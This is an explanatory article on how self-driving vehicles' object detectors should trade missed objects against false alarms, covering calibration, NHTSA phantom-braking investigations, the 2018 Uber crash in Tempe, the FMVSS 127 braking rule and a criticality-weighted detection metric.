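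Weighing misses against false alarms is the better starting point for choosing among responses, because it compares the harms directly and gives the least total harm if the weight is right. A limit is better suited to a promise made to the public, such as ISO's example of one accident per X kilometres. Taylor and colleagues plan, but have not yet tested, a system that combines the two by calculating a threshold each way and using the lower one, which reports more objects. This protects against giving misses too little weight. If even the lower threshold gives too many misses or too many false alarms, the vehicle should drive more slowly or not at all.

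A miss limit that counts every object equally also has the main defect of average scores. The detector could find all the parked cars, miss the pedestrians, and still have a miss rate below 20%. The limit should apply only to objects that are dangerous to miss.

### When the score is not a probability

The expected-cost rule requires the probability p, but a detector outputs only a confidence score. The score is calibrated if it matches p, so that about 80% of boxes scored 0.8 are correct.

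In practice, a detector's scores often differ from its precision. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tested a camera-based and a lidar-based detector on nuScenes. It sorted the boxes into 25 groups by score, measured the gap between the average score and the precision in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighting each group by its number of boxes. The resulting calibration error was 8.6 percentage points for the camera-based detector and 15.5 for the lidar-based one.

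Developers can correct much of this after training. In isotonic regression, one common method, they use labelled data to fit a curve that converts each score into the precision observed at that score. The curve never slopes downwards, so the order of the boxes doesn't reverse. With a separate curve for each class, Beemelmanns and colleagues reduced the errors to 3.0 and 1.9 points. When they tested the corrected detectors on artificially degraded sensor data, the errors rose to 7.4 and 7.1. Their method, which adjusts the correction when a candidate looks unlike the training data, did slightly better at 7.2 and 6.9.

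The team averaged these results over thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60, so they are weak evidence about a threshold of 0.001. Taylor and colleagues kept boxes with scores as low as 0.001, and their estimated probabilities had a calibration error of only 0.11 percentage points on BDD100K. Most boxes with such low scores have almost no chance of being real, which keeps the average gap between estimated probabilities and actual frequencies small. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) names this crowding of detections near zero as a drawback of the measure. An error of 0.11 percentage points, or 0.0011, is also slightly larger than the 0.001 threshold.

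Checking calibration at that level takes a lot of data. Among 25,000 boxes with a true probability of 0.001, about 25 are real, and chance would typically move that count by about 5 either way, or 20%. Labeling mistakes also matter more, since a person who overlooks one real object in every 1,000 such boxes would miss nearly all the real ones.

Scores that are too high cause extra false alarms, and scores that are too low cause extra misses. Taylor and colleagues found scores that were too low in the DAWN fog images. They set λ at 10, which puts the threshold at 9.1%, but 17% of the boxes near that threshold were real. At that rate, the vehicle misses one real object for every 4.9 false alarms it avoids. That is about half the ratio the developer chose, in weather where drivers want more caution.

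A change of place can have a similar effect even if every object looks the same. Elkan gives a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another. Suppose a detector is well calibrated where 1 candidate in 100 is real, and it gives a box a probability of 0.05. Where only 1 in 10,000 is real, the same box has a probability of about 0.0005, which is below the threshold of 0.001. The formula assumes that only the base rate has changed, which isn't true in fog, because fog also alters how objects look. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) adds that the errors can differ by class, object size and region, so a single correction for the whole detector may not fix them.

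Developers can avoid the problem by choosing the threshold empirically. Elkan recommends this for classifiers that rank cases well but give poor probabilities. Taylor and colleagues offer a version for detectors, in which the developer tries every score threshold on labelled images and keeps the one with the lowest λ × misses + false alarms. The scores then only need to rank the candidates roughly correctly. However, the method depends on labelled images that resemble those from the road, and it gives one threshold for all objects, so the planner doesn't get the probabilities it would need to choose between slowing down and stopping. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds* also points out that good calibration doesn't remove the need to test the miss rate.

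### Disagreement about the price

No experiment can determine how many needless stops are worth accepting to save a life. The passenger bears most of the delay from a false alarm, while a miss may kill a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk. A company that sets λ by what its customers tolerate will probably set it too low for pedestrians.

Still, the disagreement matters less than it first appears to. People don't need to agree on the value of a life in dollars, since the decision depends only on how many times worse a missed object is than a false alarm. If one person sets λ at 100 and another at 10,000, their thresholds are about 0.01 and 0.0001. Both would reject a threshold of 0.30, and they disagree only about candidates between 0.0001 and 0.01. There may be very many of those, though, and in the invented example the two would choose different thresholds, because 475 lies between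 their values of λ.

They may also disagree about what to count. Elkan shows how easily this can go wrong, using a well-known set of costs for bank loans. It includes a cost for rejecting a good customer but none for rejecting a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same after either rejection. A developer makes the same kind of mistake by counting the delay from a needless stop but not the equal delay from a necessary one. With a λ of 1,000, this lowers the threshold only from 1/1,000 to 1/1,001. Treating false alarms as mere delays when some cause collisions would be a much larger error, since it understates C_fa and makes the threshold too low.

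### Objects that receive no score

Lowering the threshold can recover an object only if the detector has produced a box for it. Even when Taylor and colleagues kept every box with a score of at least 0.001, between 11% and 18% of the objects had no matching box. If 15% of dangerous objects had no matching box, recall could never exceed 0.85, however heavily misses were weighted.

The share of dangerous objects that never receive a box may well be smaller, because the count included distant and partly hidden objects. It also required a box to overlap the real object closely, so it treated an object with a badly placed box as having none. But the result undermines any claim that a low enough threshold makes a detector safe. It also violates an assumption in the method of Andéol and colleagues, whose guarantee requires the error to fall to zero at the most permissive setting. Taylor and colleagues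 accordingly report that a detector cannot meet a limit on misses that is below the share of objects that never receive a box.

Calibration can't reveal missed objects, because the detector gives them no score to compare with the truth. Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, point out that an ordinary detector also gives no probability that an area without boxes is really empty. They built a network that estimates how many object centres to expect in any part of an image. If the estimate for the area ahead is N, the probability that the area contains no centres is e^(−N). For N = 0.001, that probability is about 0.999, which leaves about a 1 in 1,000 chance that something is there.

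A planner could apply the expected-cost rule to that figure and slow down for a doubtful stretch of road even if there is no box in it. On street images from German cities, the predictions for small areas had calibration errors of about 0.002 to 0.003. These errors are two or three times the threshold of 0.001, though other detectors don't provide such predictions. A version that also predicts the size of each object, and so whether any part of it extends into the area, had errors of about 0.07 to 0.11. Its mean average precision was between 49% and 55%, compared with 57% and 59% for two standard detectors. If the network detects no trace of the pedestrian, N will be close to zero where she is standing, and the planner will treat the road as clear.

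## When do false alarms become a danger themselves?

False alarms become dangerous when the vehicle stops for one and another vehicle hits it. They are also dangerous when there are so many that drivers or engineers weaken the vehicle's response, because it may then fail to brake for a real object. In the extreme case, a detector reports obstacles everywhere and so misses none. If it does this while the car is parked in a driveway, a car that brakes for every reported obstacle stays there and harms nobody. If it starts doing this on a motorway, the car stops and becomes an obstacle itself. Ceccarelli and Montecchi treat a false alarm as an interruption of service, which describes the parked car much better than the one stopped on a motorway.

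### How a needless stop causes a crash

Suppose the ego vehicle brakes for nothing, and the driver behind starts braking just as hard 1.5 seconds later. By the time both vehicles have settled at the lower speed, the gap between them has shrunk by

speed lost × reaction time

In an emergency stop from 100 km/h, the ego vehicle loses about 28 metres per second of speed, so the gap to the vehicle behind shrinks by about 42 metres. A driver following one second behind has only 28 metres and hits the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle slows by 15 km/h and then holds its speed, the gap shrinks by only about 6 metres. A needless slowdown is much less dangerous than a needless stop, although a loaded truck that brakes more weakly, or a driver looking at a phone, needs more room in either case.

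The estimated harm of a false alarm should include these collisions, and it helps set the probability at which a vehicle should respond. Suppose one needless emergency stop in 100 causes a rear-end collision, and such a collision is as bad as 200 delays. The average needless stop then does as much harm as three delays, counting the delay itself. If missing a pedestrian is as bad as 1,000 delays, it is now as bad as about 333 needless stops, and the threshold for an emergency stop rises from about 0.001 to about 0.003, which is still far below 0.30. With these invented numbers, the risk of rear-end collisions justifies stopping for fewer doubtful objects, but it doesn't justify ignoring an object that has a 1 in 10 chance of being a person.

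A vehicle that stops in a travel lane is a hazard until it moves. *NHTSA*, an article in the US trucking magazine Land Line, describes an investigation of certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints that they had braked automatically with no obstacle in the road. Some of the trucks stopped completely in the travel lane. The investigation began in May 2023 and was still active in November 2026.

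### What regulators found about phantom braking

Drivers call this kind of braking phantom braking. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has investigated it in several car models, and the results vary considerably.

The mildest case involved about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the cars slowed suddenly while cruise control or one of Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance systems was on. They typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, often on sunny roads with shadows across them. The cars didn't stop completely, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown. NHTSA received 1,182 complaints, and Tesla had 25,731 reports of its own, but investigators identified no collisions.

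NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". Tesla had released software updates in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The agency added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes hard when it calculates that a collision is imminent. NHTSA has opened two investigations into reports of false braking by AEB in Honda cars. In April 2024 it upgraded its investigation of the CR-V and Accord to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, after 1,294 consumer complaints. With duplicates removed, reports from all sources included 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related. In 2025 NHTSA opened a similar analysis of about 295,000 Insight and Passport vehicles, based on 475 reports, three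 of which alleged a crash (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*). In December 2025 a car-complaints website listed that case as pending, with no recall (*Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002*).

The contrast fits the calculation above, since false emergency braking can reduce speed far more than the typical Tesla slowdown. The evidence is weak, though, because the crashes are allegations, people who crash may be more likely to complain than people who were only startled, and none of these counts is a rate per kilometre driven. Still, the Honda reports are enough to show that a false alarm can do more than cause a delay.

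They also suggest how false alarms could make people distrust a safety system. Honda told NHTSA that some customers might not have adequately understood the system. Many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had called it normal. Land Line reports that truckers commenting on a proposed federal braking rule described trucks braking for the shadow of an overpass or for guardrails on a curve. A driver who expects false braking may switch the system off, if the vehicle allows it, and then has no automatic braking when a pedestrian steps out.

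Tesla has also faced an investigation of the opposite error. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 2.4 million cars with Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system the driver must supervise. The software allegedly failed to detect when poor visibility had degraded its performance, and so failed to warn the driver properly. NHTSA closed this preliminary evaluation in March 2026. A manufacturer can therefore have too many false alarms in sunshine and too few warnings in poor visibility, and a single change to the detection threshold would make one of those problems worse.

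### The fatal crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90 SUV, was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise. Engineers had deliberately weakened the vehicle's response because they were worried about false alarms. The final report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's records.

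The system's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the SUV was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) and was roughly 108 metres away. The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. The last column of this table gives a rough estimate, calculated from the recorded speeds, of the steady braking (in metres per second squared) that would have stopped the SUV before it reached her.

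| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, not in the SUV's path | 2 |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | 2 |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | 3 |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left | 3 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and other | alternately stationary and along the left lane | 3 to 4 |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | 4 |
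| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | 4 |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | 7 |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane | 8 |

The changing labels mattered because the system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as either standing still or travelling along the next lane.

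The correct label might have helped, but the system gave pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could predict from a pedestrian's observed speed and direction that she would cross elsewhere, but only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. The NTSB concludes that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians.

In a benchmark that scores each class separately, such as nuScenes, a box labelled "vehicle" around this woman would count as a missed pedestrian and a false vehicle. But the planner needed the information that something was moving sideways towards the SUV's lane, whatever its class. A lower detection threshold would not have supplied that information, since the system already had an object in the right place for most of those 5.6 seconds. The system failed in how it handled an object it could not classify with confidence.

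### One second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the situation became an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that increased by more than 5 metres per second squared per second.

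The system then began what Uber called action suppression. It held back its planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert her when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the vehicle perform unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

After the delay, the system was designed to brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it was designed to sound an alert and slow the vehicle gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the SUV hit her. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the SUV was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked only after hitting her.

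The SUV was about 22 metres away when the delay began. Tempe police determined that it could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Full braking then might just have avoided hitting her, but brakes take a moment to build up pressure, so the SUV would more likely have hit her at a much lower speed.

However, removing the delay alone would have made little difference. Uber's other limit meant braking took 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, so the SUV would still have hit her at about 35 mph (56 km/h). The restrictions on emergency braking together mattered more than the one-second delay, and the prediction failure mattered more still, because it used up the 4.4 seconds in which moderate braking would have been enough.

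Uber had some reason to worry about needless braking. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test vehicles were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. The NTSB doesn't say how many of those followed a false alarm, and people also run into cars that have braked for good reason.

### The missing backups

The restrictions depended on the operator. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, describes her as the primary countermeasure in an emergency. She was supposed to judge whether a collision was imminent or the system had made a mistake. But while the SUV was moving on public roads, she had spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and didn't look up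 for about 5 seconds. The NTSB found that if she had been attentive, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking were also unavailable because they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible. The systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have picked up each other's signals as their own, and the brake module could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

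Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. The SUV avoided her in 17 of the 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The SUV was also travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. Even so, a second system that braked earlier could have compensated for the first.

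The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that the Arizona Department of Transportation's oversight of automated vehicle testing was weak. The NTSB did not include action suppression in the probable cause, but it found separately that withholding emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

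Uber then made three changes, none of which required the detector to find more objects. The system now kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and it could brake as hard as its limits permitted to lessen an unavoidable collision. Uber also made Volvo's warning and emergency braking available while its own system was driving. The NTSB judged that restoring the Volvo systems reduced the risk.

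### Rules that limit both errors

A regulator can require a car to brake for real obstacles and also to ignore certain harmless ones. The main US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, requires all new light vehicles to have automatic emergency braking that responds to vehicles and pedestrians. NHTSA adopted it in May 2024 and amended it that November in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

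According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the rule requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and to detect pedestrians by day and in the dark. The car must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at speeds up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

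The standard also has two false-activation tests, described in *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* by the test-equipment maker 4activeSystems. In the first, the car drives towards a steel trench plate. The standard's text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines this as a rectangular plate often used to cover unsafe pavement during roadworks. The plate is a useful test because flat metal can reflect radar strongly. In the second, the car drives between two vehicles that are outside its path. A car fails either test if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 metres per second squared) to any braking by the driver.

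For comparison, a car that loses 15 mph over two seconds, the middle of the range in the Tesla complaints, decelerates at about 0.34 g. A car that braked that hard in one of these tests would fail, though the Tesla slowdowns came from cruise control and other driver assistance rather than emergency braking.

The two tests cover only two of the many possible causes of false alarms. A car could drive over the steel plate and between the two vehicles without braking, but still brake for the shadow of a bridge. The tests also set no limit on how often a car may brake needlessly in ordinary traffic, which leaves the overall false-alarm rate to the manufacturer.

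Carmakers have objected to the rule partly on these grounds. The president of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, predicted in November 2024 that it would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers", according to National Law Review. The group challenged the rule in court in January 2025, but the case has been on hold since February 2025.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for automatic emergency braking from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031 for major carmakers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones (FenderBender, *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*). The change is still a proposal, although some headlines call the deadline extended. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that NHTSA cited tests in which current systems struggled at high speed and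 in low light. Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, which called the proposal "an unnecessary delay" that further endangers road users.

A system that struggles in the dark can miss pedestrians, and a manufacturer that makes it more sensitive to pass the pedestrian tests may produce more false alarms. But delaying the standard would also leave more pedestrians undetected. If NHTSA's estimate is right and no carmaker complies early, a two-year delay would mean roughly 720 deaths that the standard could have prevented. The true number would be lower, because many cars already have some form of automatic braking that carmakers will keep improving.

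### Slowing down before braking hard

The vehicle can slow gently for a doubtful object and brake harder only as the evidence grows. This makes false alarms less harmful because the vehicle loses little speed before it rules out the object.

Suppose a car travelling at 72 km/h (20 metres per second) detects what may be an obstacle 60 metres ahead. If it waits one second for more data, it has 40 metres left and needs about 29 to stop, which leaves 11 to spare. If it slows at 2 metres per second squared during that second, it has 41 metres left and needs only about 23, which leaves 18 to spare. If the detection turns out to be false, the car has lost about 7 km/h, and a driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react has come 3 metres closer.

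In the Tempe crash, steady braking at about 2 metres per second squared from the moment the radar first detected the woman would have been enough to stop the SUV. Braking that mild, about 0.2 g, would pass the false-activation tests of FMVSS 127 even if the object had been a steel plate. Uber's system did not slow for her while it was uncertain, and when it finally calculated that a collision was imminent, it first held back its braking and then selected a gradual slowdown.

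However, a graded response takes time. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car can stop in time only by braking fully at once. If it spends half a second on confirmation, it hits the pedestrian at about 32 km/h. The car must therefore either brake hard on weak evidence or risk hitting the pedestrian. It can reduce this risk only by driving more slowly past places where people might be hidden.

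The planner also needs each new frame to add evidence. Suppose a candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real, and each camera frame is three times as likely if an object is there as if it isn't. Five independent frames raise the probability to about 20%. But if all five show the same shadow, they may provide little more evidence than one frame, which leaves the probability near 0.3%. A planner that treats them as independent will brake harder and harder for a shadow. The system in Tempe made the opposite error. Several seconds of observations should have added up, but it kept discarding the object's earlier positions.

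Mild false alarms can also do harm when there are many of them. A car that slowed for every false alarm in Taylor and colleagues' night-time tests would crawl even on an empty road. A metric called False Speed Reduction measures this needless slowing. Driving slowly is dangerous where other traffic is fast, and drivers who get used to pressing the accelerator at every slowdown may do so when the object is real.

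The good outcome in the Tesla investigation depended partly on those drivers, who could see that the road was clear and usually overrode the braking before the car lost much speed. A driverless car has nobody to press the accelerator, so a persistent false detection can turn a gentle slowdown into a complete stop. The planner can avoid many of these slowdowns by ignoring doubtful objects that could not get in the car's way. But it should still slow for a possible pedestrian at the kerb, who could be in front of the car within two seconds.

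## How can the danger of a missed object be put into a number?

Researchers can score the danger of a missed object by how far away it is, how close it will come to the self-driving vehicle and how soon it will get there. Ceccarelli and Montecchi combine these three quantities into a criticality between 0 and 1 for each object, and use the criticalities to weight precision and recall. A detector is therefore penalized much more for missing a car on a collision course than for missing one driving away. However, their model also gives the highest possible criticality to some objects that are 45 seconds away.

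### Predicting how close an object will come

The model starts with the positions and velocities of the ego vehicle and the object, and ignores height. Subtracting the ego vehicle's velocity from the object's gives the relative velocity, which is how the object appears to move to a passenger in the ego vehicle. The rest of the calculation can then treat the ego vehicle as stationary.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). Car A is 9.8 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right, travelling in the same direction at 5.1 metres per second, so the ego vehicle gains on it at 4.9 metres per second. If neither car changes its velocity, they will be closest after 9.8 / 4.9 = 2 seconds, when car A is directly alongside, 2 metres away.

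In general, if p is the object's position relative to the ego vehicle and v is its relative velocity, the time t to the closest point and the distance r at that point are

t = −(p · v) / |v|²

r = |p + t × v|

where p · v is the dot product, the sum of the products of the forward and sideways components. Ceccarelli and Montecchi find the same point by intersecting two lines. A negative t means that the object has already passed its closest point and is moving away.

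The model measures distance between the centres of the vehicles, so two cars that are each 1.8 metres wide and pass at a measured distance of 2 metres have only 20 centimetres between them. It also assumes that both vehicles keep moving in a straight line at a constant speed. Its designers left out acceleration because they expected errors in estimating it to add too much noise.

### Three scores and one criticality

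The model turns each of the three quantities into a score with the same formula,

score = max(0, 1 − (x / Z)²)

where x is the quantity and Z is a limit that the developer chooses. The score is 1 when x is zero, 0.75 at half the limit and 0 at the limit or beyond.

The distance score, k_d, uses the object's present distance. The collision distance score, k_r, uses the distance at the closest point, and the collision time score, k_t, uses the time to reach that point. If the object is moving away, k_r and k_t are both 0. The criticality k is then

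k = 1 − (1 − k_d) × (1 − k_r) × (1 − k_t)

Reliability engineers use this formula for the probability that at least one of three independent components works. Ceccarelli and Montecchi stress that their scores are not probabilities. They chose the formula because it keeps k between 0 and 1, increases k when any score increases, and makes k equal to 1 whenever one score is 1.

One of their settings has limits of 30 metres for distance, 20 metres for collision distance and 8 seconds for collision time. This table shows how it applies to car A and to car B, which is 28 metres away and receding.

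| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Present distance | 10 m | 28 m |
| Closest distance | 2 m | moving away |
| Time to closest point | 2 s | moving away |
| k_d | 0.889 | 0.129 |
| k_r | 0.990 | 0 |
| k_t | 0.938 | 0 |
| Criticality k | 1.00 | 0.129 |

Ceccarelli and Montecchi applied the same limits to a real nuScenes frame in which a camera-based detector had missed several cars. One car very close to the ego vehicle had a criticality of 0.98, and another nearby had 0.89. A third, within 30 metres but heading in a different direction, had 0.60. Others had a criticality of 0 because they were more than 30 metres away and not on a collision course.

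### Weighting recall and precision

Safety-weighted recall measures how much of the criticality in a scene the detector found:

safety-weighted recall = Σ k′ (found) / [Σ k (found) + Σ k (missed)]

Here k is the criticality calculated from the ground truth, and k′ is the criticality calculated from the detector's estimates of position and velocity. If those estimates are accurate, a detector that finds only car A has a safety-weighted recall of 1.00 / 1.129, or 0.886, and one that finds only car B has a safety-weighted recall of 0.129 / 1.129, or 0.114. Ordinary recall is 0.5 in both cases.

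Reliability-weighted precision does the same for false alarms:

reliability-weighted precision = Σ k (correct) / [Σ k′ (correct) + Σ k′ (false alarms)]

Suppose the detector finds both cars and also reports one that doesn't exist, so ordinary precision is 0.67. Weighted precision is 0.53 if the false car is directly in the ego vehicle's path, with a criticality of 1, and 0.90 if it is 28 metres away and receding.

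This weighting captures some of the danger of false alarms, even though the measure is meant for reliability. A falsely detected car just ahead is more likely than one driving away to trigger an emergency stop and thus cause a rear-end collision. But the model doesn't consider whether another vehicle is following closely.

The third measure, critical average precision, combines the other two over all detection thresholds. It uses the formula for average precision (AP), with weighted precision and weighted recall in place of the ordinary ones. A detector has a different critical average precision for each combination of the three limits.

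### Nine detectors and 1,500 settings

Ceccarelli and Montecchi tested the model on nine detectors from MMDetection3D, an open-source collection. Seven are lidar-based variants of PointPillars, and the other two, FCOS and PGD, use only cameras. They ran all nine detectors on the 150 scenes of the nuScenes validation set and scored only cars, so the results don't cover pedestrians or cyclists.

They varied the two distance limits from 5 to 50 metres in steps of 5, and the time limit from 2 to 30 seconds in steps of 2. That makes 10 × 10 × 15 = 1,500 settings. For each, they ranked the detectors by critical average precision and compared that ranking with the one by AP.

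The two rankings differed in 567 settings (38%) when a predicted box had to be within 0.5 metres of the real car to count as correct, and in 1,425 settings (95%) when the limit was 4 metres. REG1.6, the detector with the highest AP, often lost first place to SSNREG. This table shows both detectors in the four settings for which the paper lists full results.

| Matching limit | Limits for distance, collision distance and time | AP: REG1.6 | AP: SSNREG | Critical AP: REG1.6 | Critical AP: SSNREG |
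|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 20 m, 20 m, 8 s | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.7895 | 0.7903 |
| 1 m | 20 m, 25 m, 10 s | 0.837 | 0.835 | 0.8769 | 0.8806 |
| 2 m | 10 m, 35 m, 8 s | 0.874 | 0.872 | 0.8837 | 0.8912 |
| 4 m | 20 m, 25 m, 4 s | 0.889 | 0.886 | 0.9264 | 0.9293 |

The counts of changed rankings make the effect look larger than it was. With the 0.5-metre limit, no setting changed more than four of the nine positions. In the setting shown in the table, two pairs of neighbours swapped places, one pair separated by 0.0008 and the other by 0.0002. With the 2-metre limit, REG1.6 fell from first place to fourth, but second, third and fourth place were 0.0002 apart. A slightly different set of recordings might reverse gaps that small. The four settings are also among those that changed the rankings most, so SSNREG's lead in all of them doesn't show that it usually ranks first.

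The matching limit affected the scores much more than the weighting did. FCOS's AP rose from 0.118 with the 0.5-metre limit to 0.804 with the 4-metre limit, probably because a camera-based detector often misjudges distance by more than half a metre. Weighting by criticality changed no detector's score by more than about 0.12 in the four listed settings.

The experiment shows that the choice of detector can depend on which objects count, at least when the candidates have similar scores. All nine detectors date from 2022 or earlier, so the results can't help anyone choose one today. The experiment also doesn't show that a detector with a higher critical average precision causes fewer crashes, though *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024) later compared the model with a score based on a planner's output.

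### How many false alarms the dangerous cars required

SSNREG's trade-off between misses and false alarms looked better under the weighted measures. As its ordinary recall rose, its ordinary precision quickly dropped towards 0, so it could find nearly every car only by reporting many that didn't exist. But with a 1-metre matching limit, some settings gave it a weighted precision above 0.8 and a weighted recall of at least 0.9.

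This supports the rule that a detector should prioritize dangerous objects, because it suggests that a detector can find most of them without raising an unmanageable number of false alarms. The evidence is limited to one detector and some of the 1,500 settings. Part of the improvement comes from giving little or no weight to distant cars, which are harder to detect.

A weighted recall of 0.9 is still far from safe. If a busy street has ten cars with a criticality near 1, a detector with that score misses about one of them in every labelled frame. Like ordinary recall, weighted recall also does not measure how long each miss lasts.

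### Choosing the limits

A developer has to choose the three limits before comparing detectors, because the scores depend on them. For both detectors that Ceccarelli and Montecchi examined in detail, critical average precision was highest with limits of 25 metres, 5 metres and 2 seconds. They warn that limits this short may be impractical.

If a car is 30 metres away and will pass 6 metres from the ego vehicle in 2 seconds, its criticality is 0.99 with limits of 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds on these three values. With the limits that give the highest scores, its criticality is 0, although a small change in either vehicle's speed or direction could lead to a collision. A developer who chose limits to maximise the score would therefore give no weight to cars like this one.

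A distance limit is better chosen by starting from the intended use. With the braking performance assumed earlier and one second to react, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 28 metres to stop, so a limit of 30 metres is just enough. At 100 km/h it needs about 83 metres, well beyond the 50-metre range of nuScenes. A limit that suits a city can therefore be too short for a motorway, and longer limits can't be tested properly on nuScenes.

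### Distant objects with the highest criticality

Ceccarelli and Montecchi say the setting of 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds covers cars within 30 metres, and cars whose path will bring them within 20 metres in the next 8 seconds. The formula doesn't quite do this, because k_r depends on how close an object will come but not on when it will do so.

Suppose an object is 45 metres away and approaching the ego vehicle in a straight line at 1 metre per second. Its distance score is 0 because it is beyond 30 metres, and its time score is 0 because it will take 45 seconds to arrive. But its closest distance is 0, so k_r is 1 and the criticality is 1. A stationary car 45 metres ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 100 km/h has the same criticality, although the ego vehicle will hit it in 1.6 seconds unless it brakes or steers away.

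The model is right to give the second object a high score despite its distance, but it can't distinguish the two cases. One possible correction is to multiply k_r by k_t before combining the result with k_d, so that an object must be coming both close and soon:

k = 1 − (1 − k_d) × (1 − k_r × k_t)

The slow object then has a criticality of 0, the stationary car has 0.96, and car A has 0.99. This version drops the requirement that causes the problem, which is that k must be 1 whenever any of the three scores is 1.

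Ordinary traffic also gets high scores. A car in the oncoming lane might pass with its centre 3.5 metres from the ego vehicle's, which gives a k_r of 0.97. Ceccarelli and Montecchi show a line of cars whose k_r is close to 1 because they are passing just to the right of the ego vehicle. A planner needs information about such cars, since it might otherwise steer into them. But if most cars in a scene have a criticality near 1, weighting them by criticality changes little.

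Suppose one car is on a collision course and has a criticality of 1, while nine oncoming cars each have 0.97. If a detector misses only the car on the collision course, its ordinary recall and its safety-weighted recall are both 0.90. The weighting distinguishes car A from car B because car B is driving away, but it barely distinguishes a car that will hit the ego vehicle from one that will pass safely beside it.

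The correction makes little difference here. If both vehicles are travelling at 50 km/h, an oncoming car 45 metres away will pass in about 1.6 seconds, and even the corrected criticality is 0.93.

### Criticality does not measure harm

Missing car A counts about eight times as much as missing car B (1.00 against 0.129). In the earlier example, ignoring a pedestrian ahead did 10,000 units of harm and ignoring a parked car behind did none. Criticality can't represent differences that large unless the less important object scores almost exactly 0. A detector that found eight cars like car B but missed car A, the dangerous one, would still have a safety-weighted recall of about 0.51.

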